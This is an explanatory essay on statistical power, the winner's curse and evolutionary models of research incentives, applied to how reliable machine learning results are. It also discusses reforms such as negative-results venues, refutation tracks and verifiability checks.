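
| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
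| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 9,796 | 0.67 points | 0.97 points |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

They estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. The true share is probably lower, because they judged the likely size of an improvement from published improvements, which are exaggerated. Published effects are exaggerated in medicine too. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a clinical trial of median power that reaches significance overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average.

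A reader can correct for the winner's curse by *shrinking* the published lead towards zero. If the true improvements in a field average zero and have standard deviation τ, the best estimate is

observed lead × τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

With a τ of 1 point, the library's lead of 1.5 points shrinks to about 0.5. If the researcher had used 10,000 questions and 20 runs of each method, it would shrink only to 1.3. Van Zwet and Cator show that for very large leads this correction removes the bias, even if readers look only at the most impressive results. But the correction requires the right τ, and it accounts only for chance, not for badly tuned baselines like those that Wen and colleagues found had exaggerated the speedups of new optimizers.

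### Where a prior could come from

Nobody knows what share of new machine learning methods really work. Retests of published methods give only indirect evidence, because those methods had already succeeded in their inventors' experiments. The share that survives a retest therefore estimates the chance that a published improvement is real, and the prior for an untested idea should be lower. Zhao and colleagues retested changes to the transformer and found that about 30% helped, and about 10% still counted as improvements after a correction for the number of tests. If publication multiplied the odds that a change works by 1.7, as in the tilted experiment, these survival rates would imply a prior between about 6% and 20%. That range includes the 10% used above, though a change can also fail a retest because it suits only certain models.

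The size of past improvements is easier to study. Card and colleagues fitted a regression to 119 published comparisons on GLUE, and the task and the baseline's accuracy explained 69% of the variation in the size of the difference. A reader could use this regression to notice when a claimed gain is unusually large, but not to learn how many attempts failed, because researchers seldom publish those.

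To set a prior, a reader also has to choose which past methods to count. A new learning-rate schedule, a new kind of attention and a well-tested method applied to a new language probably have very different priors. An explanation can raise the prior if it has already predicted other results correctly, but one invented after the result should not raise it.

The choice of prior matters more to a theorist than to an engineer, because a theory usually relies on several findings at once. If each of five independent findings has a 53% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 4%. At 90% each, it is 59%.

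An engineer can try the method. If a real improvement would save the library $10,000 a year and a trial costs $500, a 16% chance of success justifies the trial. The engineer also needs less certainty before acting. With the library's lead and a τ of 1 point, the new method has about a 71% chance of being better by any amount, which is reason enough to use it if switching costs nothing.

Companies make this kind of choice when they run A/B tests, showing two versions of a product to different users. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), which draws on eBay's experiments, finds the 0.05 threshold "much too conservative" for choosing between versions in a single experiment. However, small gains are as hard to detect in an engineer's trial as in the original study. The library would still need thousands of questions to confirm a 1.5-point lead, and it might reasonably decide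 not to try.

### The natural selection of bad science

The prior, the power and the false positive rate depend partly on researchers' habits, and therefore on which habits a field rewards. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) uses an evolutionary model to show how those habits could get worse even if every researcher is honest. The paper begins with psychology, where researchers have known since 1962 that their studies have too little power. Yet 44 reviews covering 1960 to 2011 show no improvement, with an average power of 24% to detect a small effect.

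The argument requires only what Darwin required of organisms. Research habits vary, they affect how much a lab publishes, and students take them to their own labs. In the model, 100 labs differ in power, in how often they replicate earlier work, and in *effort*, a number from 1 to 100 for how carefully they work. A lab with power *W* and effort *e* has a false positive rate of

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

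so more effort means fewer false positives. In each time step:

1. Each lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(*e*), so careful labs start fewer.
2. The lab usually tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. Otherwise it repeats a published study.
3. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. They publish all replications.
4. A new finding earns the lab 1 point and a replication earns 0.5. If another lab confirms the finding, its discoverer gains 0.1. If the replication fails, the discoverer loses 100.
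5. The oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. From another random ten, the lab with the most points founds a new lab, which copies its habits with occasional small changes.

With power fixed at 80% and no replication, the formulas give:

| Effort | False positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting value) | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
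| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

Labs that happen to be slightly less careful publish more, so they start more of the new labs. After many generations, effort falls to its minimum. This happens without any lab cheating or changing its methods to get ahead. Smaldino and McElreath compare it to the evolution of long necks in giraffes, which did not require any giraffe to stretch its neck.

Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and each failure carried a 100-point penalty. To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath ran a simpler version with only two kinds of lab and no evolution. With enough replication, the average careful lab scored higher than the average careless one. But some careless labs were lucky enough not to be caught, and these had the highest scores. In the full model, the top scorers start the new labs, so carelessness still spread.

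*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer rebuilt the paper's model from its written description without looking at the original code. Four of the five figures matched. The fifth didn't, because an error in the original code had made every lab replicate at the starting rate of 1%, whatever its own habits. Rerunning that code would have reproduced the error. With the error fixed, labs at first did almost nothing but replications, because journals accepted them all, and put less and less effort into them. Once effort was low enough, new findings were rewarded more, and replication declined again. Effort still collapsed, so the original conclusion stands, as Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed in a correction.

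### Choosing better hypotheses

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, labs pick hypotheses as if from a bag with their eyes closed. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let them look. In their version, a lab that makes the least possible effort picks hypotheses with a 1% chance of being true, and more effort raises that chance towards 25%. They simulated three situations without any replication:

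- Every hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. Effort collapses.
- Every hypothesis has a 25% chance of being true. Effort collapses again.
- Labs can raise the chance from 1% towards 25% through effort. Effort rises, and false positives become rare.

A ready supply of good hypotheses is worse than having to work for them, because a lab that has one loses nothing by becoming careless. When finding good hypotheses takes work, a slightly lazier lab picks more false ones. It still tests them fairly carefully, so it rejects most of them and publishes less.

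The careless state also remains stable, and replication alone doesn't move a field out of it. Replication does make the careful state easier to reach when labs can also improve their hypotheses, so Stewart and Plotkin recommend developing better theory rather than relying on replication alone.

Their result is less reassuring than it sounds. The model has a single number for effort, so a lab can't choose its hypotheses well and then test them badly. In their equations, less careful testing always produces more positive results, so if labs could reduce their effort on testing alone, they would publish more, and the careful state would probably collapse. A machine learning lab can easily do this by choosing a good idea and then spending little time on the baseline. The careful state also survives only because labs change in small steps. A lab that jumped straight to calling every hypothesis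 true would publish more than any careful lab.

### How well the models fit machine learning

The models' assumption about rewards fits machine learning well. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, complain that researchers abandon methods that don't beat the best existing score because such methods are unlikely to be published. Habits also spread as the models assume, through students and copied code.

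The penalty for being wrong is much smaller in machine learning than in the models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that conferences generally cannot correct a paper or force its withdrawal. One study put the retraction rate for AI papers at 0.05%. Replication failed to stop the decline in the model even with a penalty of 100 points, so it should have less effect in machine learning.

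Cheap computing helps less than one might expect. Even if careful work took no extra time, the least careful lab in the table would still publish more than five times as many papers as the most careful, because most of the less careful lab's advantage comes from false positives. By Stewart and Plotkin's logic, a tool that gave every lab good ideas for free wouldn't restore careful testing either.

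The models differ most from machine learning in how replication happens. Their labs choose at random which published findings to repeat, whereas machine learning researchers test a method by trying to use it, so the methods people care about get the most checking. Narang and colleagues observe that the most widely used transformers include few of the many published changes, and that the adopted changes tend to help reliably across many tasks. The methods in daily use are therefore probably much more reliable than the average published method, which supports the view that open competition corrects errors.

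Researchers are often rewarded long before their methods prove useful. Karl and colleagues cite a review of 2,212 studies on using machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers examined the best 62 closely and found none fit for clinical use. Users who give up on a method also rarely leave a record. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who discovered that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but reported the error only on Twitter because he or she thought the community would not value a paper about it. A paper on representing documents as lists of numbers has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

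Because use tests only whether a method works, and not why, competition also gives theorists much less protection than it gives engineers.

### Reforms

These models are a reason to judge a reform by whether it changes the rewards for careful and careless work. Since 2019, NeurIPS has asked authors to complete a checklist about whether their papers give the details needed to reproduce the results. The checklist makes some omissions harder to overlook, but a lab that gets more positive results from careless work can fill it in and keep its advantage. The reproducibility challenge that NeurIPS also ran in 2019 covered only 173 of that year's 1,427 accepted papers.

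The checklist has not led to a lasting rise in code sharing either. In *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied. They also found that papers with code have, on average, more than twice as many citations as those without. That should encourage authors to share their code, though better papers may simply be more likely to come with code.

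Publishing *negative results*, experiments in which a method failed to beat existing ones, would change the rewards more. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as a lab at the starting level of effort. If journals accepted all results and rewarded them equally, it would publish only 1.6 times as many, purely because it works faster. Readers could also use published failures to estimate how often new ideas work, which they need for a prior. Karl and colleagues add that publishing failures would keep other teams from repeating the same experiments.

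But a failure can be as hard to interpret as a win. A method may fail because of a bug or poor tuning, and an experiment with 50% power misses half of all real improvements. Efforts to create venues for such results have had mixed success. An online journal for negative results in machine learning has been almost inactive in recent years, while the NeurIPS workshop *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* has lasted longer.

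Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a track for papers that refute or criticize earlier ones. Their examples include a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022. Critics later showed that a standard baseline outperformed its method, and that its proof relied on assumptions stronger than its conclusion. Such criticism often appears in blog posts, or in papers that few people read. One published critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes.

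A refutation can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that declared a defence against manipulated images ineffective, then had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments. They propose strict reviewing and a right of reply for the original authors. In the corrected simulation by Kohrt and colleagues, labs produced many careless replications when journals accepted every one, which suggests that both safeguards are necessary. A track that rewarded only successful refutations would encourage people to report faults that aren't there.

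NeurIPS has chosen a broader version, making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official conference track for the first time in 2026. In *MLRC 2026*, a blog post announcing the track, NeurIPS explains that it wanted to reward work that the usual emphasis on novelty overlooks, and that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the papers don't appear in the conference proceedings.

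These rules reduce the risk of careless replications and of rewarding only refutations. The main weakness is scale, since the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, while NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. So few papers can't do much to change what researchers in the field are rewarded for, although the awards may help. Three of the researchers who had proposed the refutations track won one of these awards for a critique of *min-p*, a rule for excluding unlikely words when a language model generates text.

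Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences can make everyone share code, and propose a smaller requirement. Authors would submit their training logs, the model's outputs and the program that computes the score, and reviewers would check that these match the paper. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring program took about five minutes and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. Conferences could also check a random selection of work. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) reproduced the decline in Smaldino and McElreath's model and then simulated random audits as a remedy.

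The proposed check would catch copying mistakes and faulty scoring programs, and it would make invented results harder to pass off. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could still forge the files or train on the test data. A more common problem is an unfair comparison with genuine logs, as when a researcher tries 20 settings of the new method and only one of the baseline. Reviewers could detect this only if authors had to submit the logs of every tuning run for both methods.
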